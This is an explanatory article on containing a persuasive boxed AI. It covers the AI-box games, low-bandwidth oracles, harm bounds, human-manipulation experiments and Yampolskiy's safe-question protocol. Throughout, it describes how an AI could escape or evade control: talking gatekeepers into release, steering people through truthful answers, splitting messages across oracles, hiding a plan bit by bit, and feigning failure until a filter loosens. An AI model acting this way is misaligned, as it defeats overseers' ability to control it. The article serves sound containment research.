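# Containment designs meant to withstand a persuasive boxed AI

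## The boxed AI and the people who guard it

A boxed AI is an AI whose operators let it affect the world only through one controlled channel to themselves, usually a text screen. People have proposed boxing for a system that may turn out to be very capable before anyone can verify its goals. The operators would run it on a sealed computer, with no network connection and no control over machinery, and decide later whether to trust it with more. An oracle is a boxed AI that is allowed only to answer questions. A gatekeeper is a person who talks to the boxed AI or who can decide to release it. Release is any step by which people give the AI access to the world beyond its channel, such as plugging in a network cable, copying its software to an outside machine or giving it control of a robot.

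A boxed AI needs some channel to the outside. A box that leaked no information would be safe but pointless, because an AI is useful to people only if it has some effect on them, and even watching it lets information out. Designers can choose how much information gets out, in what form, and who reads it.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the options for containing oracles. They thought physical isolation was fairly easy and saw the human operators as the weak point. Isolation relies on familiar tools such as locked rooms, shielding and computers without network ports, all of which engineers can inspect before anyone switches the AI on. Operators can't be isolated from the AI in the same way, because an oracle is useful only if someone reads its answers and takes them seriously.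 An AI that can't break out may still be able to persuade an operator to release it.

### Talking its way out, and steering from inside

A containment design has to withstand two ways an AI can influence its gatekeepers. The more familiar way is to persuade them to release it. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, lists some obvious approaches. The AI could promise its liberator wealth and power, claim that only it can prevent some catastrophe, or ask for outside resources to cure all diseases. It could also predict a disaster, wait for it to happen, and then say that it could have prevented the disaster if it had been free. This last approach is difficult for a gatekeeper to handle because everything the AI says may be true.

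An AI can also influence what people do through its choice of answers while staying in the box, which is harder to notice than an attempt to get out. Suppose the operators ask for a drug against some disease and the AI finds five that work. It could offer the one whose manufacture requires a kind of factory that suits its own ends. The patients would recover and the factory would be built, without the AI telling a lie or any gatekeeper making a decision that felt like a release.

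A guard may refuse to open the box but follow the AI's advice on everything else, or may distrust its advice but give in when it pleads for freedom. Any design therefore has to be tested on both whether the AI can talk its way out and whether it can steer people through its answers while it stays in.

Both tests assume that the hardware and software are secure, so they exclude escapes through exploitable bugs, stray radio signals from a circuit, and the unknown physics that Bloom and Multicore mention among the more speculative ways out. Real systems may well be insecure, but an AI that can break out by these means doesn't need to persuade anyone. If the system is secure, the AI can affect the world only through people who read its answers.

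### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used bets to test many people's first response to the problem, which is that they would simply refuse to let the AI out. He would play the AI in a private text chat, a doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released him.

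Those games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards, which later players have mostly used. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate freely inside the fiction but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it deliberately and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends or require the AI to face a committee.

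Other rules give the AI player an advantage within the fiction. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both players then proceed as though it were real. The gatekeeper cannot say that the cure killed the patients, because the AI player supplies the results of all tests. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed and resume the conversation.

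Yudkowsky played three more games, which he described in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could get out, and one offered $5,000. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped, writing that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who held out, treated release as a serious question throughout, but wrote that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to Yudkowsky, quotes the remark.

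The conversations remain secret. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he did not want readers to go over a transcript and conclude that they would not have fallen for it, which is harder to do when they do not know what happened to the gatekeeper. He has revealed only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

Other people have since tried the AI's part, with mixed results. The most persistent was Tuxedage, a player on the online forum LessWrong. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported that Tuxedage had won once as the AI in 2013, after a defeat earlier that year (the other win in the title was as the gatekeeper). Tuxedage lost two more games as the AI within weeks. The gatekeeper in one, Alexei, had paid $300 to play and put his chance of losing at 2 per cent. The other game lasted five hours and took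 about 17,000 words. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had nearly given in, and Alexei thought he would have lost if he and Tuxedage had not changed the rules so that he, rather than the AI player, decided the facts of the fictional world. Tuxedage later won again, for a record of two wins and three losses as the AI.

Preparation and confidence have predicted the outcome poorly. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, a player known as Double threatened to send hours of the most disgusting text on the internet, line by line, unless the gatekeeper opened the box. The gatekeeper typed "Acknowledged". Double was bluffing and eventually forfeited. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes a 2024 game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to another human, but gave in after about four hours. Justin Corwin played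 the largest series. According to Bloom and Multicore, he played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all of them.

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the log of a game that the AI won, published with the gatekeeper's consent. The recording missed one stretch, which the two players reconstructed from memory. The gatekeeper had put the AI's chances at zero, and pinkgothic, who played the AI, expected to lose too. pinkgothic's character was a friendly AI that wanted to help mankind. The gatekeeper set the pace with questions for two of the two and a half hours, but still let the AI out. The most popular comment under the log supports Yudkowsky's worry about publishing, because its writer insists that they would never have done what this gatekeeper did. The same reader still found the log a convincing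 picture of what would happen with a real boxed AI, because *someone* would let it out.

### What so few games can show

Yudkowsky rightly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 per cent for the true success rate. That calculation also assumes the gatekeepers were a random sample, but they were volunteers, most of them from a small community that already took the danger of AI seriously, and Corwin picked his own gatekeepers. Reporting is lopsided as well. In the comments on Datawitch's account, several readers mention winning as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease", and one wonders how many such victories go unreported because they seemed too predictable to write up. Tuxedage, who had good reason to exaggerate the AI's chances, called an AI victory the exception.

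Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 and $20 but only one of the three played for thousands of dollars, and the gatekeeper who released him in that one has since said that he went in meaning to be indifferent to the stakes. Higher stakes may have made the other gatekeepers hold firm, but the kind of opponent also changed. At first Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded to release the AI, while he thought the later ones were merely curious. A cash bet is also an odd substitute for the real stakes, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the AI's arguments. A real gatekeeper would have far more to fear from release and, if the AI really could cure diseases, far more to gain.

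Some gatekeepers who care about AI safety may have let the AI out because a reported escape would draw attention to the cause. Outsiders can't check, because the transcripts are secret. This motive would explain some of the wins better than others. It fits badly with Yudkowsky's later decision to play for high stakes, where he lost twice in a row, and with the near misses that Tuxedage's paying opponents described even though admitting them hurt their pride.

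This leaves only a modest claim, though it does answer the original boast. Some people who have decided beforehand to refuse will still release a persuader of human ability after a few hours of text conversation. Nobody knows how many would.

SoundLogic, the gatekeeper in Tuxedage's first win, was later asked whether he stood by his decision. After some thought, he said he did not, and described having been in a "let the AI out of the box phase". If that is typical, the AI only needs to persuade someone for as long as it takes to open the box, and a compulsory delay before release might help a great deal. The games cannot test this, because Yudkowsky's protocol lets the AI player skip any waiting period the gatekeeper asks for.

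The AI-box experiments also test a very weak arrangement, in which a lone guard has full power to release the AI and no colleague to consult. The serious proposals all add protection by shortening the AI's answers, removing its motive to persuade, putting a program between it and its readers, or requiring several people to agree. In an online thread titled *The AI Box Experiment*, the commenter Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, the colleague noted, and very few get out that way, because they face a system of rules and sanctions rather than a single decision-maker. Yudkowsky listed several versions with a committee of gatekeepers as possible further tests but had no time to run them.

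The games deliberately don't test whether an AI could steer events through its answers. Under the protocol, the AI player has still not won if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology device, or gives the AI a restricted internet connection that a real system could obviously exploit. This rule makes sense for Yudkowsky's purpose, which was to settle whether words alone could make someone choose to open the box, but it means that a gatekeeper could "win" while doing everything the AI needed.

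### How strong a persuader

Whether a design works depends on who is inside the box, and it helps to separate three levels:

- A human-level persuader is about as good as a capable person who has prepared well. Every AI player in the games belongs here.
- A better-than-human persuader is somewhat more effective than the best human. Experiments that measure how far AI systems shift people's opinions bear on this level.
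- A far-superhuman persuader is so far beyond the best human that nobody has met anything like it, and there is only argument to go on.

If an ordinary person can persuade a lone gatekeeper in a game lasting one evening, a stronger persuader can presumably do it too, and more often. But when a gatekeeper beats a human, we can infer very little from that about how the same gatekeeper would fare against a stronger persuader. Datawitch points out that a real superintelligence would have more speed, knowledge and time than a human player. A professional gatekeeper would face it for eight hours every working day, whereas Datawitch lasted about four hours in all.

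*AI-box experiment* does not accept even the upward step. It disputes the premise that people are persuadable in general, and suggests that a wider gap in intellect can make persuasion harder, as when an adult tries to convince a two-year-old that they do not want a cookie. The objection has some merit, since stubbornness is a real defence and the protocol allows it. But the toddler resists the argument because they cannot follow it, and parents have other ways of getting a child away from the cookies. A gatekeeper who understands the AI's answers well enough to use them does not have that kind of protection.

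## Oracles limited to short answers

Every player who talked their way out in the AI-box games had hours of free conversation. If one argument failed, they had time to try another, and they could use the gatekeeper's replies to choose it. The simplest way to strengthen the box is to remove that conversation. Throttling does this by limiting how much information the AI's answers can carry.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) cited the games in *The AGI Containment Problem* when they recommended a similar restriction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with the broad abilities of a person.) They advised people to stop holding two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and to handle even its log files and performance figures with great care above a higher level. They did not say where either level lies. Operators would have to guess, because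 they learn how capable a system is by testing it, and the tests may themselves be unsafe. This is a reason to limit an AI's output early, before anyone is sure this is necessary.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures into light, medium and heavy by how much they burden developers. They class an off switch within easy reach as light, and restricting the AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions as heavy. They accept that this restriction would keep the AI from talking its way out, but expect it to make the AI much less useful and much harder to study.

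### Yes, no or undetermined

In their 2012 review of containment, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". An answer to a yes/no question carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among three carries about 1.6. Picking one letter from an alphabet of 32 takes five bits, so twenty yes/no answers can hold about as much as a four-letter word. Promises of wealth, threats of catastrophe and appeals to pity all need a longer message, so this oracle looks very safe if the danger is an AI that argues for its freedom.

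Even if the oracle can give only short answers, the people questioning it can supply the argument for release themselves. If frightened officials ask whether connecting it to the internet would stop an epidemic, a one-bit "yes" is enough to persuade them. The design therefore works only with a rule about what people may ask.

Operators also have to count every way in which the output can vary. An oracle that can say yes, say no, or stay silent has three possible answers. One that says yes or no at any second it chooses within an hour has 7,200 possible replies and can send almost 13 bits. Holding every answer back until a fixed time closes that timing channel. Log files open a much wider channel, since an engineer who reads them to find out why the oracle said "no" is no longer limited to its short answers. Babcock and colleagues want the container to guarantee that logs show the computation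 the AI performed. This would stop the AI from writing whatever it likes in the logs, but what it computes would still determine what the engineer reads.

A further precaution is to reset the AI after each answer by restoring it from a saved copy, so that it can't remember how people reacted to its last answer and adjust the next one. Babcock and colleagues require the container to return the hardware to a pristine state, which means the AI must never have had the access to rewrite firmware or leave data behind for the next test.

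Even a perfect reset erases only the AI's memory. The gatekeepers still remember the earlier answers, and their next question will often reveal them. A restored copy can also work out what an identical copy would have said the day before, so it may be able to continue a plan it doesn't remember making. Resetting makes long schemes harder, but whether the AI has any reason to pursue one depends on its goals.

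### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed a formal model of throttling in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They deliberately assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets more reward from escaping than from anything else it could do. A design that is safe under those assumptions should also be safe with a weaker or friendlier oracle.

In the model, a person asks a question and the oracle makes a single move, picking one output from the set {o1, o2, …, on, e}. The outputs o1 to on are ordinary answers, and any of them ends the episode. The output e is an answer that would eventually lead people to release the oracle, such as a brilliant plea or a blueprint for a machine with a hidden function. By assumption, e brings the maximum possible reward and every other output brings strictly less, so an oracle that is free to choose will always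 choose e. Rewarding it for good ordinary answers doesn't help, because that reward is always smaller than the reward for e.

A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of permitted answers, L = {l1, l2, …, lm}, that people fix beforehand and that excludes the escape answer e. The oracle would still get a higher reward from e but cannot send it. Among the answers it can send, the one with the highest reward is the one its operators wanted. The oracle doesn't need good intentions for this to work, as long as the list contains no escape answers.

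If the list of possible answers consists of "yes" and "no", or the names of thirty companies, people can judge whether each one is safe. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do damage, and allowing only messages shorter than K.

K is the weakest part of the design. Studies of persuasion with capped messages can guide the choice of K only for persuaders of the ability tested, and a message's length is a poor guide to its effect. For example, a "yes" can start a war if the question was whether to start one. K must therefore depend on the question and the reader as well as the machine. Who writes the list of possible answers also matters. A choice between two finished blueprints takes one bit, but the reader sees two long documents, so the one-bit limit gives no protection if the AI drafted them.

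The list of possible answers and the reward together define the question. To find out which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the reward R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the named company's eventual rank. With three companies, naming the best earns 1, the second 0.5 and the worst 0. The operators need not state the question, since a sufficiently intelligent oracle could infer it from the list and the circumstances. This lets them use the oracle for goals they can recognise but can't define.

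### Answers that are dangerous in combination

The argument so far covers one answer. Over many answers, an oracle that maximizes its total reward could send a series of individually harmless outputs that together amount to e. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that the reward be episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only its score on the current question and gives no weight to the state of the world afterwards. Such an oracle has no reason to give a slightly worse answer now in order to score better on later questions.

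Several oracles can recreate the problem even when each has an episodic reward. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which gives them a list of 32 safe answers. If their question has 1,024 possible answers, it needs 10 bits, so they might build two oracles and ask one for the first five bits and the other for the last five. Although each half is on the safe list, the combined answer is one of 1,024 possible pairs, which nobody has checked.

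The danger of splitting an answer between two oracles depends on when the operators can score the first one. If they can verify its half alone, they reward it and shut it down before starting the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from a joint message, because its score is settled before anyone could read one. If they can't judge the first half without the second, neither oracle has been rewarded when people read the combined answer. Each can then contribute half of a dangerous message, and if the message gets them released, both receive far more reward than honest answers would have earned.

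This design thus works best for questions that break into small parts people can check one at a time. For example, engineers might need to find one faulty component among 1,024. The first answer identifies one of 32 racks, and the engineers replace that rack to see whether the fault goes away. If it does, they ask which of the rack's 32 components is faulty. The design is poorly suited to finding a 10-bit password, because the lock opens only when all ten bits are correct, so people can't check five of them separately.

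These designs assume that developers can build an oracle with an episodic reward and that it will care about nothing else. The second assumption is more doubtful. Armstrong's post *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, and the discussion under it soon raised this problem. One commenter called reasoning from incentives "a doomed game". On this view, the important question is which systems training would actually produce, and showing that episodic behaviour earns the highest reward does not show that training will find a system that wants only that reward. An AI with some other goal could score perfectly on every question while it waits for a chance to pursue that goal.

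### When an answer changes the outcome

A low-bandwidth oracle's answers can alter the facts they are about, because people read them and act on them. If a trusted oracle names a company, investors will buy shares in that company, and the price may rise for that reason alone. A separate design, which rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, would avoid this.

Suppose that, if the oracle said nothing, shares in company A would rise by 8 per cent over the week, those in B by 5 and those in C by 1. If being named adds two points, the oracle should still name A, which would then rise by 10. If it named B, B would rise by only 7, less than A's 8, and the oracle would earn a reward of 0.5. But if being named adds ten points, any company the oracle names will rise the most, since even B would reach 15 and C 11. All three answers then earn the full reward, so even a faint preference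 of the oracle's own would determine which company rises most, while the oracle appeared only to predict it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke state a condition that rules this out. They put a blank answer, ∅, on the list and call a reward *top answer preserving* when

arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)),

with both sides taken over all answers o′ in L. The left side is the answer that would score best in a world where the oracle had stayed silent. The right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle gives it. In the example the two sides agree when being named adds two points (both pick A) and disagree when it adds ten. The condition allows the answer to have effects, provided that they don't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

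Operators can rarely check the condition directly, because they never see the world in which the oracle stays silent, but they have some indirect ways to keep it honest. To choose among research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke would fund the one the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Operators can judge the projects entirely subjectively. The example in *Contest* runs for a year and uses a hypothetical list of a million AI safety projects.

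The comparison removes one distortion, but the reward still depends on what people think of the project at the end of the year, so the oracle should pick whichever project will impress them most by then. That may be the best project, or it may be one that impresses people because it changes them or the world they live in. A commenter under *Contest* described an extreme case in which a hostile AI is about to appear somewhere else and one of the listed courses of action would stop it. If the hostile AI would take control before the episode ends and set the oracle's reward to the maximum, the oracle does best by recommending a different action, even though its reward is purely episodic and the list was approved.

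### A ceiling on the harm

The protections above depend on what the oracle wants or on how well people vetted the list. Counting the possible answers gives another limit on harm, which holds whatever the oracle's motive and however clever it is.

Suppose the oracle chooses from a list of m answers, and let h1, h2, …, hm be the non-negative harms that would follow from each. Picking an answer uniformly at random would cause an expected harm of H = (h1 + h2 + … + hm) / m. Since none of the harms is negative, the largest can't exceed their sum, which is m × H. Even the most malicious oracle can do no worse than pick the most harmful answer, so it can cause at most m times the expected harm of a random choice.

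Over n questions there are m^n possible runs of answers, and the same argument applies to whole runs. It holds even if people choose later questions based on earlier answers, because a random device still produces any particular run with probability 1/m^n. The worst run is therefore at most m^n times as harmful as random answers would be on average.

An oracle that answers 20 yes/no questions can multiply the risk of catastrophe by at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, compared with answers chosen by coin toss. If operators who believed they were consulting an oracle would face a one-in-a-billion risk from acting on 20 coin tosses, no oracle could raise that risk above about one in a thousand.

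A form of this bound appears in published work on quantilizers, which are AIs that pick at random from the top few per cent of actions, ranked by how well they serve the AI's goal, instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them to stop powerful systems from finding bizarre routes to their goals. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports, Taylor showed that picking from the top 10 per cent has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the underlying distribution of actions, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times. An oracle that chooses the worst of m^n equally likely runs is the limiting case of a quantilizer, with only one item in its top slice.

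*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal version. A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the underlying distribution is. If the side effects its goal leaves out are never beneficial and do an average harm of k under that distribution, their expected harm under the quantilizer is at most k/q. Setting q to 1/m^n gives the bound above.

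Carey's theorem also shows why harm must never be negative. Suppose one answer would kill a thousand people and the other would save a thousand. The average harm is zero, so the theorem's limit of twice the average is also zero, yet the worst answer kills a thousand people. If good side effects can be worth up to c, Carey finds that the guarantee weakens by a further (1/q − 1) × c, which for 20 yes/no questions is about a million times c. If they have no upper limit, the guarantee disappears. Operators can avoid the problem by counting only harms. The probability of a catastrophe already meets the requirement because it cannot be negative.

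The factor grows very quickly. For each case, the table shows the highest risk an oracle could create if random answers would carry a one-in-a-billion risk.

| Permitted answers | 4 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | 1 in 62 million | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 950 |
| Yes, no, undetermined | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 17,000 | no limit |
| A list of 32 | 1 in 950 | no limit | no limit |

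Just adding "undetermined" to the list of allowed answers uses up the whole margin before the twentieth question. This fits a warning in MIRI's announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Restarting the count every Monday doesn't solve the problem. Operators could apply the bound to the new week alone, but the bound multiplies the risk from random answers, and those answers would now go to people whose trust and plans had already been shaped by earlier ones.

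Estimating that starting risk is the greatest difficulty. One in a billion is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the figure for any real question. The risk also depends heavily on what is on the list. If one of the million projects in Armstrong's example would end in disaster, a random pick carries a risk of one in a million, and the bound then allows the oracle to make disaster certain. The calculation is reassuring only where almost every possible run of answers is harmless. That may be true of release, if people would need a very particular run of yeses and noes to be persuaded, but it is much less likely to be true of ordinary influence. If answers chosen by coin flip would send a research programme the wrong way half the time, a limit of a million times that risk does not constrain the oracle.

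*How to safely use an optimizer*, a later post on an online forum for AI-safety research, applies the same reasoning to long answers. It assumes that many answers to a hard problem would be good enough and that only a tiny share of those also serve some hidden purpose. The operators use a randomly chosen mathematical function to rule out most of the possible answers in advance, and the oracle must find a good one among the rest. Suppose a trillion answers are good enough, a thousand of them are dangerous, and the function keeps one in a million. About a million good answers remain, and the chance that any dangerous ones remain is at most one in a thousand. The answer can be as long as the problem requires, provided that a program can check that it works.

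As with K, someone has to guess the numbers. If the filter is too strict, no good answer survives, and if it is too loose, a dangerous one might. The post notes that operators will be tempted to relax the filter and try again when the oracle returns nothing, so an oracle with its own aims could pretend to fail until the filter is loose enough. Comparing several different oracles might expose the pretence, unless they all follow the same strategy. The filter is also weaker against steering, because plans to take over the world may be extremely rare among good answers, while answers that tilt events slightly in one direction could be common. If half of all workable drug designs need a certain kind of factory, a random filter will leave plenty of them for the oracle to choose from.

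### Steering one bit at a time

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2012 that even their three-answer oracle could influence research by repeatedly answering "undetermined" to questions about one line of work and giving definite answers about another. Scientists would drift towards the questions that got results. No single reply would need to be demonstrably false, because "undetermined" is very hard to refute.

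In principle, a yes/no oracle can transmit any plan or computer program, because each can be written as a string of zeros and ones and each answer can supply one digit. The oracle could answer honestly until its users trust it completely, then work pieces of a plan into later answers, returning to good behaviour whenever somebody grows suspicious. People who can't see the whole plan might carry it out step by step. A user who wanted a forbidden program might also get around the oracle's limits deliberately, by asking for each digit in turn over thousands of questions. The threat is less plausible with honest users, who would have little reason to ask for digits. Their questions have meanings of their own, so the oracle would have to hide its plan inside answers that also keep proving correct.

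Throttling helps by slowing the oracle's output. At ten yes/no answers a day, an oracle would need more than two years to send a kilobyte, which is about 8,000 bits. But it can steer people without sending them a plan, by pushing them towards choices already open to them, and there is experimental evidence that this takes very little information.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs to influence people's choices without using language. In the first experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the program decided which of the squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could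 not simply assign more rewards to the target.

The researchers first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the task. They then trained the program against this simulated player before testing it on 157 new participants recruited online. These participants chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards.

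In simulations, the program began by rewarding choices of the target until the player settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. When the player strayed from the target, the program briefly rewarded it more often. With players who tended to alternate, it learned to place a reward on the other square just after they had tried it and left. Each face gave the participant at most one bit of information and accurately showed whether the chosen square had produced a reward.

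Later results suggest that even the elaborate training was unnecessary. An international competition used the same kind of task, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side, and tested the entries on 3,521 people. In *Behind RaCaS*, one team of entrants reports that their algorithm produced an average preference of 69.8 per cent for the target. The algorithm rewarded the target in a regular pattern that people could follow, and broke off the pattern when they strayed. According to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), people preferred the regular side by about two to one even though this left them relatively worse off. The organisers, however, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models of choice work better than qualitative psychological principles. A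 trained model and a fairly simple rule moved people about equally far, so it hardly matters to the gatekeepers of a boxed AI which approach is better.

An oracle that says "undetermined" is much like the program with the sad face. It controls when people get successes and failures, and they use those results to decide where to look next. Fixing all the questions in advance would stop the oracle from reacting to the people it was steering, but the second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues suggests that this would weaken the effect without removing it. Over 350 trials, participants had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared in 10 per cent of trials. The program chose only the order of the shapes and had no information about how a given person was responding. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when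 the order was random.

The third experiment is the closest to a gatekeeper's situation because it involved trust. A human investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass any part of it to the program. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor passed on, and the program then returned nothing, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. One version was trained to earn as much as it could. With 209 people, it made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once the investors trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second version, trained to even out the earnings, did so with another 155 people.

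Five options in each of ten rounds make about 9.8 million possible sequences, or roughly 23 bits. That is only slightly more than 20 yes/no answers carry and too little for a single sentence, but it was enough for a small neural network to win people's confidence and then exploit it. The result is consistent with the m^n bound, under which the program could have done millions of times as much damage as random play.

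The experiments probably overstate how easily an oracle could steer careful people. Participants played for cents, had no reason to suspect that an opponent was steering them toward a target, and had little to go on except the rewards. In the task with the squares, neither side was better, so participants were easy to push either way. Scientists who use an oracle have their own knowledge and experiments, and colleagues who disagree with them. However, the programs were tiny compared with the systems people want to box, and they had not interacted with the participants before. Gatekeepers who can check an answer before acting on it have a defence that these participants lacked, but only for questions whose answers they can check.

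## Multiple-choice questions that people could answer alone

A one-bit answer can do great harm if the question was whether to start a war, so it makes sense to restrict the questions as well as the answers. *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposes a protocol that does both. People may ask a boxed AI only "safe questions", which a person could answer without help from a superintelligence. The AI chooses from a restricted set of answers, and a group of experts can review each question before anyone asks it. Yampolskiy also wanted only unintelligent programs to handle the AI directly.

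The protocol responds to an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Yampolskiy (2012) reports in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* that Chalmers thought confinement impossible because any useful information people got out of the AI would affect them. The answer to a safe question still affects people, but it leads them to do something they might have done anyway.

The same chapter quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of its own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. At that ratio, the prisoner has 114 years to think for every hour its masters take to make a decision. But if they accept only the letter A or B as an answer, it cannot give them the advice.

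Allowing an AI only two possible answers is close to the strictest option. The chapter describes oracles ranging from one that may answer any question to one that may say only "yes", "no" or "unknown" about a single topic. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) says that Yampolskiy's protocol comes with a classification of communication levels by how much information passes through them.

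### Two cures, three years each

Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work. Each would take about three years to develop and test. If the scientist starts with the wrong one, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later. So the scientist asks the AI which to try first.

Suppose that exactly one of the two treatments works. A scientist who picks by coin flip loses 1.5 years on average, because a wrong pick delays the cure by three years and a right pick causes no delay. An honest oracle that knows the answer prevents this loss. A hostile oracle always names the wrong treatment, so the cure arrives three years late. That is twice the average loss from the coin flip, and the m^n bound allows at most a doubling for one question with two answers. The lie leads only to a trial that the scientist might have started with anyway.

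Whether to ask the oracle at all depends on how likely it is to be honest. A scientist choosing between two cures does better to follow its advice than to flip a coin if that chance is above one half. With more candidates, a lower chance is enough. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a prize lies behind one of N doors and the player may open only one. A player who knows nothing about the doors should follow the oracle whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N.

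The cure example follows the same rule. With ten candidates, of which one works, testing in random order delays the cure by 13.5 years on average. A hostile oracle can make the first test fail by naming a candidate that doesn't work, but the scientist then ignores it and tests the rest at random, for an average delay of 15 years. Compared with random testing, an honest oracle therefore saves an average of 13.5 years, while a hostile one adds only 1.5.

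| Candidates | Average delay without the oracle | Honest oracle | Hostile oracle | Ask if the chance of honesty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | 1.5 years | 0 | 3 years | 50% |
| Ten, equally likely | 13.5 years | 0 | 15 years | 10% |
| Two, one thought 90% likely | 0.3 years | 0 | 3 years | 90% |

The last row shows why Yampolskiy wanted the possible answers to be equally likely. If the scientist already has good reason to favour one cure, an honest oracle can do little to improve the choice, but a hostile one could make it much worse.

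A scientist who thinks the oracle is probably hostile might do the opposite of what it recommends. But an oracle that expects this can tell the truth, and the scientist will choose the option that doesn't work. The oracle can't exploit a coin flip in this way, so a scientist who can't judge its honesty does better to flip a coin.

"Safe" also has a narrow meaning here, since the protocol only limits the damage, which can still be terrible. If the disease kills a million people a year, the hostile answer leads to 1.5 million more deaths than a coin flip would on average.

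### What the options leave open

Yampolskiy believed the protocol was "verifiably secure against information leaking", even against an AI that had read a full description of it. Security engineers usually require this of a design, since an attacker may well learn how it works. A one-bit answer to a question that people chose leaves very little room for a hidden message.

Babcock and colleagues go much further in their 2017 guidelines, claiming that such limits would stop even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous. That doesn't follow, because a channel with no hidden messages can still carry a harmful answer in plain view. The guidelines also list the limits of provably secure communication as a subject for future work, and quote the security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves can't break. Yampolskiy's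 abstract says only that the protocol "might delay" the harm.

The harm a plain answer can do depends on who writes the options. Suppose one of the two cures works but causes fatal heart failure ten years later, which a three-year trial won't reveal. A coin flip would pick that cure half the time, while a hostile oracle would pick it every time. Experts reviewing the question therefore need to examine both cures as carefully as if they had already decided to use them. If an AI proposed the cures, there is no longer any assurance that people might have chosen the same cure without the AI.

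If both cures work, the AI can truthfully name whichever suits its own ends, as in the earlier case of the drug and the factory. If neither works, even an honest oracle has no good answer, and the scientist wastes six years. Adding "neither" to the list would make the question more useful, but it would also give a hostile oracle a worse lie. A scientist who believed it would abandon a cure that works, and the loss would no longer be limited to three years.

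Few valuable questions pass all these checks. "What cures cancer?" fails because nobody can answer it unaided, and a question that a person could settle in an afternoon would hardly justify building a superintelligence. The remaining questions are those where people already have a short list of harmless candidates, can test each one themselves, and would save a lot of time by testing the right one first. Such questions arise in drug trials and in searches for faults or mineral deposits, but there the AI serves as a very lucky guesser, which is roughly how Yampolskiy describes it.

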